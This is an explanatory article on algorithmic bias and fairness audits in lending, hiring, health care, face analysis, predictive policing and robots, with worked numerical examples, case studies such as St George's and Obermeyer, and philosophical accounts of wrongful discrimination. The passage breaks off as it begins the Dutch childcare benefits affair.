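# Algorithmic Bias and Fairness Checks in Decision Systems and Autonomous Robots

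## What is an algorithmic decision, and when is it called biased?

Algorithmic bias usually means that a computer system systematically favours some people over others without good reason. The subject has grown with machine learning, software that finds patterns in records of past cases. Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use its predictions when they decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a benefit. A fairness check measures whether such a system treats groups of people differently, to help judge whether any difference is justified.

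Most research on algorithmic fairness is recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* dates the field's rapid growth from 2016, when journalists accused COMPAS, a risk score used in many US courts, of being unfair to Black defendants. The field grew so fast that its vocabulary never settled. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, so the terms need to be defined carefully at the start.

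### From data to action

A bank deciding on a loan application has data on past borrowers' incomes and debts and on whether they repaid. A learning procedure searches these records for patterns that connect income and debt with repayment, and the result is a model. Given the new applicant's details, the model returns a score, in this case an estimate of the probability that she will repay. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) compare an ideal score of this kind to a lookup table that gives the frequency of the outcome among people with each combination of characteristics. The bank then sets a threshold and takes an action, which is to lend to applicants whose scores are above it.

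The prediction ends with the score, and the decision needs more than the score. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, show this with a small calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the applicant repays, α the bank's profit if she does, β its loss if she defaults, and γ what the bank would earn by putting the money to some other use. Lending brings an expected profit of *p*α − (1 − *p*)β. The bank does better by lending when this exceeds γ, which happens when

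*p* > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Suppose the bank earns $100 on a repaid loan, loses $400 on a default, and has no other use for the money. The threshold is then 400/500, or 0.8. If the profit on a repaid loan rises to $200, the threshold falls to 400/600, or about 0.67, assuming the more expensive loan does not make default more likely. The bank refuses an applicant with a score of 0.75 under the first terms and accepts her under the second, though neither she nor the model has changed. The intuitive threshold of 0.5 minimises the number of mistakes, but a decision-maker has reason to want that only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad for it.

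Predictions and decisions are also judged differently. One can check a prediction's accuracy by comparing it with the ground truth, meaning what actually happened or is the case. A decision has no ground truth in that sense, so one judges it by its purpose and its effects on people. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, which is the prediction together with the rule and the people that turn it into an action affecting someone. In lending, the system includes the profit margin used to set the threshold and any loan officer who can override the score. A system that treats two groups fairly at one threshold may not do so at another.

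The harm done by a wrong score depends on the decision that follows from it. Wrongly marking someone as likely to reoffend is a grave mistake if the mark leads to jail, but may be a welcome one if it leads to a place in a support programme. Scantamburlo and colleagues also make the more contestable claim that a prediction model as such cannot be the reason for unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone that a model is itself unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without placing an unreasonable burden on everyone else. A bank that buys such a model can move the threshold for approving applicants, but this does not help it distinguish between applicants whom the model cannot tell apart. Both sides can agree that a person checking a model needs to know what follows from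 its scores to know whom its mistakes hurt.

### Two groups of loan applicants

In an invented example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 loan applicants. Of these, 600 in group A and 300 in group B would repay. In both groups, the system approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
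| – approved | 480 | 240 |
| – refused | 120 | 60 |
| Would not repay | 400 | 700 |
| – approved | 80 | 140 |
| – refused | 320 | 560 |
| **All approved** | **560** | **380** |
| Base rate | 60% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 86% | 63% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, here 600 of 1,000 people in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B. Among people for whom the outcome is true, the true positive rate is the share whom the system predicts correctly, here 480 of 600 in group A and 240 of 300 in group B. The miss rate is the remaining share, 20% in both groups. Among people for whom the outcome is false, the false positive rate is the share for whom the system predicts it anyway, here 80 of 400 in group A and 140 of 700 in group B. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are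 correct, here 480 of 560 approved applicants in group A but only 240 of 380 in group B.

Precision differs between the groups even though their error rates are the same. Group B contains fewer people who would repay and more who would not, so approving the same 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers yields fewer good loans and more bad ones.

"Positive" means only that the system predicts the outcome in question. In lending, that outcome is repayment, so a positive prediction gets the applicant a loan. In a bail hearing, it is usually a new offence, so a false positive may keep someone in jail. Sources also define the false positive rate differently. Barocas and colleagues give the usual definition, which is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly predicts as positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the share of all positive predictions that are wrong,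 which is one minus precision. The lender's false positive rate is 20% in both groups under the usual definition, but 14% in group A and 37% in group B under the encyclopedia's. A claim that a system has "equal false positive rates" is therefore ambiguous unless the denominator is specified.

The table also lists how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never learns because it did not lend to them.

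### Why a robot is also a decision system

A robot that moves among people, such as a delivery robot on a pavement, goes through the same steps many times a second. Its cameras supply the data. A model estimates the probability that a shape ahead is a person, and the robot brakes if this score is above a threshold. The designer who sets the threshold weighs needless stops against collisions, much as the bank weighs lost profit against defaults. Braking or failing to brake affects whoever is standing there, so the robot is a decision system even though those people haven't applied for anything. Its miss rate is the share of real pedestrians it fails to detect, and one can compare this rate between children and adults, or between people in wheelchairs and people on foot.

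Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, point out that an autonomous system may have no human in the loop who could notice a bias and compensate for it. They also describe how the gap between prediction and decision can arise inside the machine. For example, a monitoring system might give each person a "surveillance value" and direct its cameras accordingly. That value could represent how uncertain the system is about the person's identity, or how likely it is that the person is doing something that warrants surveillance. If one module computes the first and the next module treats it as the second, the cameras will follow people merely because the software cannot identify them, even though each module may work exactly as its makers intended.

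### Three things called bias

The lender in the table approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B. Whether that makes it biased depends on which of three meanings of the word is used, and public debate tends to confuse them. Danks and London use an older, neutral sense in which bias is any deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned only from the streets of Pittsburgh. Its model may represent Pittsburgh's traffic well but traffic in the United States as a whole poorly.

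The first meaning of bias is systematic statistical error, which occurs when predictions are too high or too low on average. Suppose a bank trained its model on records from a recession, and the model now puts every applicant's chance of repaying ten percentage points too low. If two groups of applicants have the same distribution of true chances, the bank turns away creditworthy people from both groups at the same rate. Its scores are statistically biased, but the bank has not discriminated against either group.

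People also use "bias" to mean unequal outcomes between groups, which can arise without any error. A lender with perfect foresight would approve all 600 good applicants in group A and all 300 in group B, and the gap in approval rates would widen from 18 percentage points to 30. People will disagree about whether that gap is wrong, which depends on why fewer people in group B can repay and on what the lender owes them. By contrast, a hospital that invites patients to a check-up based on accurate predictions of their risk of a disease of old age does not wrong the young by inviting far more people over seventy than under thirty.

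The third meaning of bias is wrongful discrimination, which is a legal and moral concept. A protected group is a group of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, that law or morality restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of such a trait. Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in US law, is using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Much of the law on indirect discrimination concerns what counts as adequate justification.

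Direct discrimination can occur even when group statistics show no disparity. For example, a bank might score applicants accurately, but one loan officer overrides ten approvals a year because the applicants are Catholic, and another overrides ten because the applicants are Protestant. If the two denominations apply in equal numbers and with equally good records, their approval rates will be the same, even though twenty people a year are refused a loan because of their religion.

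The three often occur together, which is why people treat one as a sign of another. Danks and London cite the share of women in aerospace engineering, 7.8% when they wrote, and in speech and language pathology, 97%. Both figures differ from the share of women in the population. Either may raise the suspicion that something is keeping one sex out, but establishing that requires further facts and a moral standard. The standards can also conflict. If the law forbids a lender to use a variable that helps predict repayment, the lender must either break the law or accept a statistically worse prediction. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, discusses the disputed claim that algorithms themselves cannot be biased, and argues that settling it requires separating the meanings of "bias" and showing how a statistical bias can lead to a morally important one.

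A fairness audit is a documented examination of a system's outputs for unjustified differences between groups or individuals. Auditors can count the differences if they have the data, but deciding whether those differences are unjustified is harder because it requires an argument.

### St George's, and an early classification

The best-known early case began in the 1970s, when Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how he and his colleagues screened written applications and wrote a program to imitate them. The program did not use machine learning in the modern sense. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen wanted to save time and make the screening more consistent. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside its human assessors, and the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.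 That stage largely determined who got an offer, since about three-quarters of applicants never got past it and about 70% of those interviewed received one.

The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, which served as proxies (variables that stand in for another). In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, walked past an office where an administrator was entering applications. Collier (2020) recalls in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* that he asked the administrator to enter one applicant as a white man, and the screen showed a score of 19. When he had the same applicant entered as a non-white woman, the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse; 19 meant an interview and 37 a rejection. Collier had improvised a paired-input test, which compares a system's outputs for two inputs that differ only in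 a sign of group membership. The official inquiry later found a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three points for being a woman, which together equal the 18-point difference Collier saw.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in the *British Medical Journal* editorial *A blot on the profession*, estimated that the school refused interviews to as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin.

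They stressed that the program had added no new bias and had only reproduced what the selectors were already doing. The school had arrived at the 90 to 95% accuracy figure by comparing the program's decisions with the panel's own choices, and no one had asked which applicants would make good doctors. A high score therefore partly reflected how closely the program had copied the panel's prejudice.

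Lowry and Macpherson note that St George's had a better record than most London medical schools, with non-European-sounding names among 12% of its students, compared with 5% at the Westminster. Anyone comparing only student bodies would have cleared the one school that had discrimination written into its software. As their editorial points out, such percentages mean little unless one knows the make-up of the applicants, and nobody had collected that information. The program at least left evidence, because a commission could read its code. Human selectors elsewhere may well have marked down the same names without leaving such evidence.

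Eight years later, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published the first widely used classification of bias in computer systems, in their 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*. They reserved the word "bias" for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate". A consistent error with no unfair result does not count, nor does an isolated unfair result. This definition is narrower than Danks and London's. They then sorted biases by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society or its institutions and enters the system through the people who build it or the practice they copy, as at St George's. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. For example, if a booking screen has room for only five flights, the sorting order favours whichever airlines it puts at the top. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the people or circumstances differ from those the designers had in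 mind. An extreme case would be a self-driving car built for American roads but used in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left, a fault that nobody could have found by inspecting its driving record in America.

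## How does bias get into a prediction?

The program at St George's was unfair because it copied unfair people's decisions, but a team with no prejudices and accurate records can also produce a biased model. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) sorts the causes into four groups: inequality already in the records, faulty selection and measurement, the fitting of the model, and feedback from the model's own outputs. The causes are easiest to follow in the order a team builds a system, starting with deciding what to predict.

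### The wrong target

A model is trained to predict a recorded quantity, called the target. Often nobody has recorded what the builders care about, so they choose something close to it. The best-documented case is commercial software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital offered people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

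The software did not use race. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict what the patient would cost the next, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked only costs would have found little sign of bias. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

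The result was different for illness. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. This is because less money was spent on their care, $1,801 a year less than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost correctly will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white one.

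The researchers then estimated in two ways how many Black patients had missed out. First, they ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which aren't known when a model makes its prediction, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of the share of Black patients a corrected model would select.

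The second estimate came from new models trained on the hospital's data with the same inputs but different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was only slightly worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model, but 14.8% of chronic conditions, compared with 10.5%.

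Doctors made the final decision on many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among people with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. Changing the prediction target to a combination of illness and cost then removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores.

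### Records of past decisions

Sometimes the target is a human decision, and the model then learns any prejudice that went into it. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual example. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

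Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but it could not rule out that they would sort candidates by other terms. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

Dastin does not report exactly what Amazon's models were trained to predict, so it is unclear whether they copied sexist recruiters. If they were trained to predict whom Amazon had hired, they may well have done so. If they only scored how closely a CV resembled those already on file, the shortage of women among past applicants could have produced the same penalty even if every recruiter had been fair. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs.

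A lender's target, repayment, is a fact rather than somebody's opinion, but the lender only observes it for people who got a loan. The lender in the previous section's table would see 86% of its borrowers in group A and 63% of those in group B repay, though only 60% and 30% of all applicants would have done so. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome for one person. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that employers likewise only see how well someone works if they hire that person, and courts only see whether prisoners reoffend if those prisoners are released.

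A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, a problem called selective labels. Its records show which approved applicants defaulted, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. If loan officers refused nearly everyone from one district on a hunch, the records contain few repaid loans from there, so a model trained on them has little evidence to correct the hunch.

The error can also favour the group that officers distrusted. Suppose they lent to people in group B only after an exceptionally good interview. Those few borrowers repay well, and a model given only their incomes and debts will predict that everyone in group B with similar figures will repay equally well. The bank can find out which error it is making only by lending to some people it would normally refuse.

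### Too few examples of some people

A model usually makes more mistakes on groups who were rare in its training data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made this concern famous, tested software that predicts a person's sex from a photograph. It first examined two collections of faces that researchers were using to test such software, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A product could therefore do well on either collection while failing badly on darker-skinned women.

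The researchers therefore assembled a new collection of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers divided the portraits into two groups, one for the three lightest types and one for the three darkest. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

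| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these error rates as one minus precision, but they are consistent with the group sizes only if they are the share of each group's faces that the software got wrong. Looking at skin or sex alone would have hidden the worst of the problem. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, and nearly all of those mistakes were on women, so the overall figure would wrongly suggest a general difficulty with dark skin.

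Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the pattern, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the parliament included people of both skin groups. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's mistakes there were on darker-skinned women. Unrepresentative training data is therefore a likely cause, but this is still an inference because the companies did not disclose what they had trained on.

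*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that the three companies had reduced the disparities and lowered their overall error by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. The faces themselves evidently did not make the original gaps unavoidable.

Face recognition matches photographs of the same person, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex. The US standards institute NIST found in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms also performed differently across demographic groups, by amounts that depended on the algorithm and its use. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* continues to track how each algorithm's error rates vary by age, sex and race. Differences between groups are shrinking in the newest software for estimating age, according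 to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (2026). In software that matches one photograph against another, the differences persist, according to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). A shortage of examples can affect any system that works from images, including a robot's pedestrian detector.

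### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Removing race or sex from the data before training may not prevent bias. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past applicants from each of two groups, A and B, all equally creditworthy. Its loan officers approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B, and did not consider where applicants lived. The two groups live mostly in different places.

| | Group A | Group B | Approved in the past |
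|---|---|---|---|
| North postcode | 800 | 200 | 560 + 80 = 640 (64%) |
| South postcode | 200 | 800 | 140 + 320 = 460 (46%) |

The bank deletes group membership from its records and trains a model to predict the officers' decisions from the postcode. Everyone in the north gets a score of 0.64 and everyone in the south gets 0.46. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves everyone in the north and no one in the south, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap in approval rates grows from 30 percentage points, when the officers discriminated openly, to 60 points, even though the model does not have group membership as an input.

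Deleting the attribute changed the scores. The average score is now 0.604 in group A and 0.496 in group B, a gap of about 0.11, which the threshold turned into a much larger gap in decisions. The deletion also changed who is harmed, because 200 people in group A are now denied loans for living among group B.

A real model may use hundreds of inputs that each carry a little information about group membership. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, reprints an article in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe a parole model that leaves out ethnicity but keeps the number of previous offences. That number partly reflects whom the police chose to arrest. The builder must either discard almost all the inputs or keep biased data. The choice is even harder when a proxy also carries legitimate information. Income, for example, differs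 between racial groups but also affects whether someone can repay a loan.

### One model for unlike groups

A model with the right target and plenty of data can still go wrong if the same input means different things in different groups. Medical spending is probably such an input, given what Obermeyer and colleagues found. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many chronic conditions a patient has from last year's spending alone. Each condition leads to $6,000 of spending in group A but only $4,000 in group B, where people find it harder to get treatment. The hospital has records of 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, and illness is equally common in both.

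The hospital fits a single rule that divides spending by a fixed amount. The amount that gives the smallest squared error over all 1,000 patients is about $5,860, close to the correct figure for the majority. A patient in group A with three conditions has spent $18,000, and the rule predicts 3.1 conditions. An equally sick patient in group B has spent $12,000, and the rule predicts 2.0.

Collecting more records from group B helps little. With 900 patients from each group, the best single divisor is $5,200, which gives predictions of 3.5 and 2.3, so the rule is now wrong for both groups. If the model also has each patient's group as an input, it can divide by $6,000 for one group and $4,000 for the other, and both predictions are right. Deleting the protected attribute would therefore cause the error the hospital wants to avoid. Whether the law allows this use of the attribute is a separate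 question.

### When decisions supply the next data

Once a system is in use, its decisions affect the records its builders will use to retrain it. Ensign and colleagues studied this in predictive policing, where software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. They imagine two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one police officer. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer patrols the matching neighbourhood. Another ball of the same colour goes into the urn only if the officer comes across a crime.

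The share of black balls is therefore both the police's estimate of B's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there. Ideally it would settle at B's true share.

Suppose a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either neighbourhood. The right split is then 50–50, but the urn has no tendency to reach it, because the officer learns nothing about one neighbourhood while patrolling the other. The final split is random and follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so a town with identical neighbourhoods is as likely to end up at 90–10 as at 50–50.

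Unequal crime rates make the problem worse. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, so that B ought to receive 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. If the urn starts with exactly that share of black balls, the chance of adding a black ball on a given day is 0.524 × 0.11, or 0.0576, and the chance of adding a red one is 0.476 × 0.10, or 0.0476. Black balls therefore make up 54.8% of new balls, which pushes their share above the correct value. The difference in crime rates is counted twice, because the officer visits B more often and also finds more crime per visit there. Repeating the calculation with the new share gives a still higher figure, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B.

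Crimes that residents report slow this process, because people can call the police even when the officer is elsewhere. If reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. But this result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both places.

The researchers also ran simulations with crime records from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use there. For the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the correct split of patrols was 56.7% to 43.3%. When the urn used only the crimes that officers discovered, it sent every patrol to the first district. PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and elsewhere were using, gave very different results from one run to the next. Both came close to the correct split once the researchers discarded some of the discovered crimes, with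 a larger share discarded where police patrolled more. For example, if 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, 90% of the crimes discovered there are discarded, along with 10% of those discovered in the other.

These are simulations, not observations of a police force, and they rely on the generous assumption that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers search people more aggressively in one neighbourhood, the correction may also fail.

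### Systems built on pretrained models

Many developers now adapt a large model that another company trained on huge collections of text or images. Ahmad and colleagues argue that bias in these systems has the same root causes as in older ones, including skewed data, the training objective, and feedback. Proxies are a particular concern. A pretrained model can turn a CV into a long list of numbers, which an employer then feeds into a hiring model. Social groups may form separate clusters in these numbers, so the hiring model can pick up group membership without being given it. The proxy is also harder to find, because none of the numbers has a label such as "postcode".

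In models that generate text or images, a stereotype can appear as a shift in the average output. A thousand pictures of engineers with hardly any women among them may be a mistake, even though a single picture of a male engineer is not. Ahmad and colleagues class this as a feedback effect, which seems doubtful, since a model could produce such pictures before anyone has used it. The studies they cite on these points date from 2018 to 2023, so their review is better evidence that the old mechanisms still apply than of how strong those mechanisms are in 2026 models.

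Whoever builds the final system still chooses what a pretrained model is adapted to predict. A hospital that adapts the best available model to predict costs will still rank patients by cost. Pretraining also doesn't give a lender any data on whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these causes can produce the same gap between groups, and an investigator often cannot tell from a system's own records which one did. In the article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint, Kusner and Loftus give the example of visa decisions. Officials who weigh an applicant's religion may leave records that look just like those of officials who weigh only nationality and occupation, because religion varies with nationality. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs an experiment or knowledge from outside the data.

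To detect a wrong target, an investigator needs a separate measure of what the system is meant to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the cause of the bias because they had the patients' diagnoses as well as their bills, and knew that the software was predicting cost. More training data would only have made those cost predictions more accurate.

If the target was a human judgement, checking the model's accuracy against those judgements won't reveal bias in them, as the St George's case showed. The investigator might instead ask fresh assessors to mark a sample of old applications with the names removed. For selective labels, even this re-marking is not enough, and someone has to find out what happened to people the system would have refused.

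Having too few examples from a smaller group and using one model for groups that differ both tend to produce more errors in the smaller group, so the two problems are easy to confuse. If the problem is a shortage of examples, adding records from that group should reduce the errors. In the hospital example, adding records barely reduced them, but including each patient's group as an input to the model eliminated them.

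To check for proxies, an investigator can try to guess people's group from the remaining inputs. In the bank example, the postcode alone identifies the group correctly 80% of the time. A paired-input test like Collier's, with only the applicant's name changed, would not have detected this proxy because the model did not use names. The investigator can then retrain the model without the suspect input and compare its predictions with actual repayment. If the predictions are no less accurate, the input was probably serving mainly as a proxy for the group.

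Feedback develops over time, so it matters when and how each record was made. If the crimes that officers discover in a neighbourhood keep rising with patrols while calls from residents stay level, the patrols are probably causing the increase. If the gap already existed when the system was first used, the system's feedback cannot have caused it, although the older records may contain a similar loop from when people chose where to patrol.

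## Why check the outputs when a decision affects rights or welfare?

Even when the cause of a gap between groups is known, whether the gap wrongs anyone depends on what makes discrimination wrong, and philosophers disagree about that. To compare their theories, suppose a lender's model is accurate in the sense that Black and white applicants with the same score repay equally often. One of its inputs is the applicant's postcode, which predicts both race and repayment. It predicts repayment because employers and schools shut out earlier generations of Black residents, who had little wealth to pass on. The lender never records race, but it refuses a much larger share of Black applicants than of white ones.

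### Disrespect, demeaning treatment and harm

The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson thinks discrimination is wrong because it disrespects people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* explains that, in his view, respecting people as equals means trying to find out their interests and giving those interests the same weight as anyone else's. A manager who fires a woman because of her sex has discounted her interests for no good reason, whether or not he dislikes women. The lender does the same if someone there chose postcode to keep Black applicants out. If nobody there thought about race, Eidelson would not call the refusals discrimination in the moral sense, though he accepts that the law can have good reasons to restrict them.

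Sophia Moreau, another philosopher, thinks people can also show this kind of disrespect through negligence, by not thinking enough about the people their policies disadvantage. If she is right, a lender that could easily find out whom its model rejects but never checks is already treating those people as less important than its other customers.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Whether an act demeans depends on its public meaning, given the history of the group, and on the discriminator having power over the victim. On this view, an employer demeans a woman by firing her for her sex, but not by firing her for the number of syllables in her surname. A lender has the power, but it is less clear what its decisions express. Openly refusing to lend in a Black neighbourhood may well demean its residents, while a score built from 300 inputs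 that no outsider sees may express nothing. Critics doubt that the message matters in itself, because a tourist who utters a slur without knowing what it means, and hurts nobody, does not seem to have done wrong.

On Hellman's separate account, indirect discrimination compounds an earlier injustice. This account fits the lender much better. Past discrimination left the residents poor, and the lender now denies them credit because they are poor. The model's accuracy is no defence, since it comes partly from picking up the effects of that injustice. But applying the account requires knowing why postcode predicts repayment. If residents were poor only because a flood had destroyed their homes, the same refusals would not compound any injustice.

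Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) focuses on harm. He describes his account as combining welfare, priority for the worse off, and desert, so a harm counts for more if it falls on people who are already badly off and have done nothing to deserve it. In the lender's case, a refusal may stop a family from buying a home, or it may spare someone a ruinous default. To apply the account, one would need to know how badly off the refused applicants are and how they would fare under a different model.

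The usual objection to the harm account is that discrimination can be harmless and still wrong. Suppose a sexist employer fires a woman who never learns the reason and soon finds a better job. Defenders can reply that the employer has a bad character but did nothing impermissible, or that a general rule against discrimination prevents more harm than judging case by case. They also have to explain why a single refusal is wrong when it adds almost nothing to a group's disadvantage.

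*Wrongful Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) concludes that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain standard cases, and that the prospects for any single-factor theory are "bleak". The lender doesn't have to choose a theory before it checks the model's outputs. It can ask its staff about their intentions, but answering most of the other questions requires figures on whom the model refuses.

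### Judging people as individuals

A refused applicant with a spotless record might complain that the lender judged her by her neighbours rather than as an individual. The standard reply is that every prediction generalises from other people. A loan officer who ignores her postcode and looks only at her income and payment history still relies on how people with similar incomes and histories behaved. Even an officer who trusts her after an interview does so because people who made a similar impression turned out to be reliable.

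The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer a weaker version of the complaint. If the applicant has ten years of rent receipts, she can reasonably ask the lender to use them instead of her postcode. The prediction would still generalise, but from something she did. The complaint is stronger when the decision doesn't require a prediction. An official can look up whether a parent holds a valid residence permit, so there is little excuse for guessing it from the parent's nationality.

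### When every lender uses the same model

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one creditworthy applicant in 100,000 will be refused by all five. If they all use the same model, one in ten will be. Each lender is equally accurate in both cases, and if 100,000 creditworthy people apply to all five, there are 50,000 wrong refusals either way. With independent mistakes, these fall on about 41,000 people, most of whom get offers from the other four lenders, whereas with a shared model they fall on 10,000 people who get no offers.

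Real markets fall between these extremes. Buying from different suppliers may not help much if their models trained on the same data and learned the same accidental patterns.

An arbitrary pattern in a model's decisions needs a justification when it excludes people from a whole market. A private lender's model might refuse graduates of one small college because a handful of them defaulted in the training data. This is arbitrary and doesn't even serve the lender. But if only that lender uses the model, it mainly hurts its own profits, and a refused graduate can borrow elsewhere. It is hard to see why applicants would have a right to the lender being good at making money. If every lender uses the model, however, the graduate cannot borrow at all.

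The harm therefore comes from the exclusion, and arbitrariness matters mostly because it leaves the lenders unable to justify it. Even an accurate model might not justify the exclusion if its only benefit is slightly higher profits. Public agencies, by contrast, have to decide according to law, so even a single arbitrary decision can wrong someone.

A fairness check can miss this problem. The 10,000 excluded people may be spread evenly across races and sexes, and an auditor with one lender's records cannot see that the other lenders refused the same people. Often, several models are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. One remedy is for lenders to pick one of these models at random for each application, so that fewer people are rejected everywhere. But the same applicant may then get different answers on different days, which a lender may struggle to explain to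 her.

### What code and good intentions leave out

Reading a rule may not reveal its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who fires everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches. The rule doesn't mention sex, so a reader has to know how tall men and women are to see that it will mostly remove women. In a learned model, the equivalent of the height rule may be spread over hundreds of inputs.

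Average accuracy can be misleading. Some face-analysis products had much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than they did overall, and reading the code would not have revealed that gap. The Dutch tax office used a model for more than six years before it properly examined whom the model was selecting.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of formal childcare. The tax office pays in advance and checks later, so parents who received too much have to pay it back. From 2011, the office focused increasingly on fraud, especially after a criminal gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

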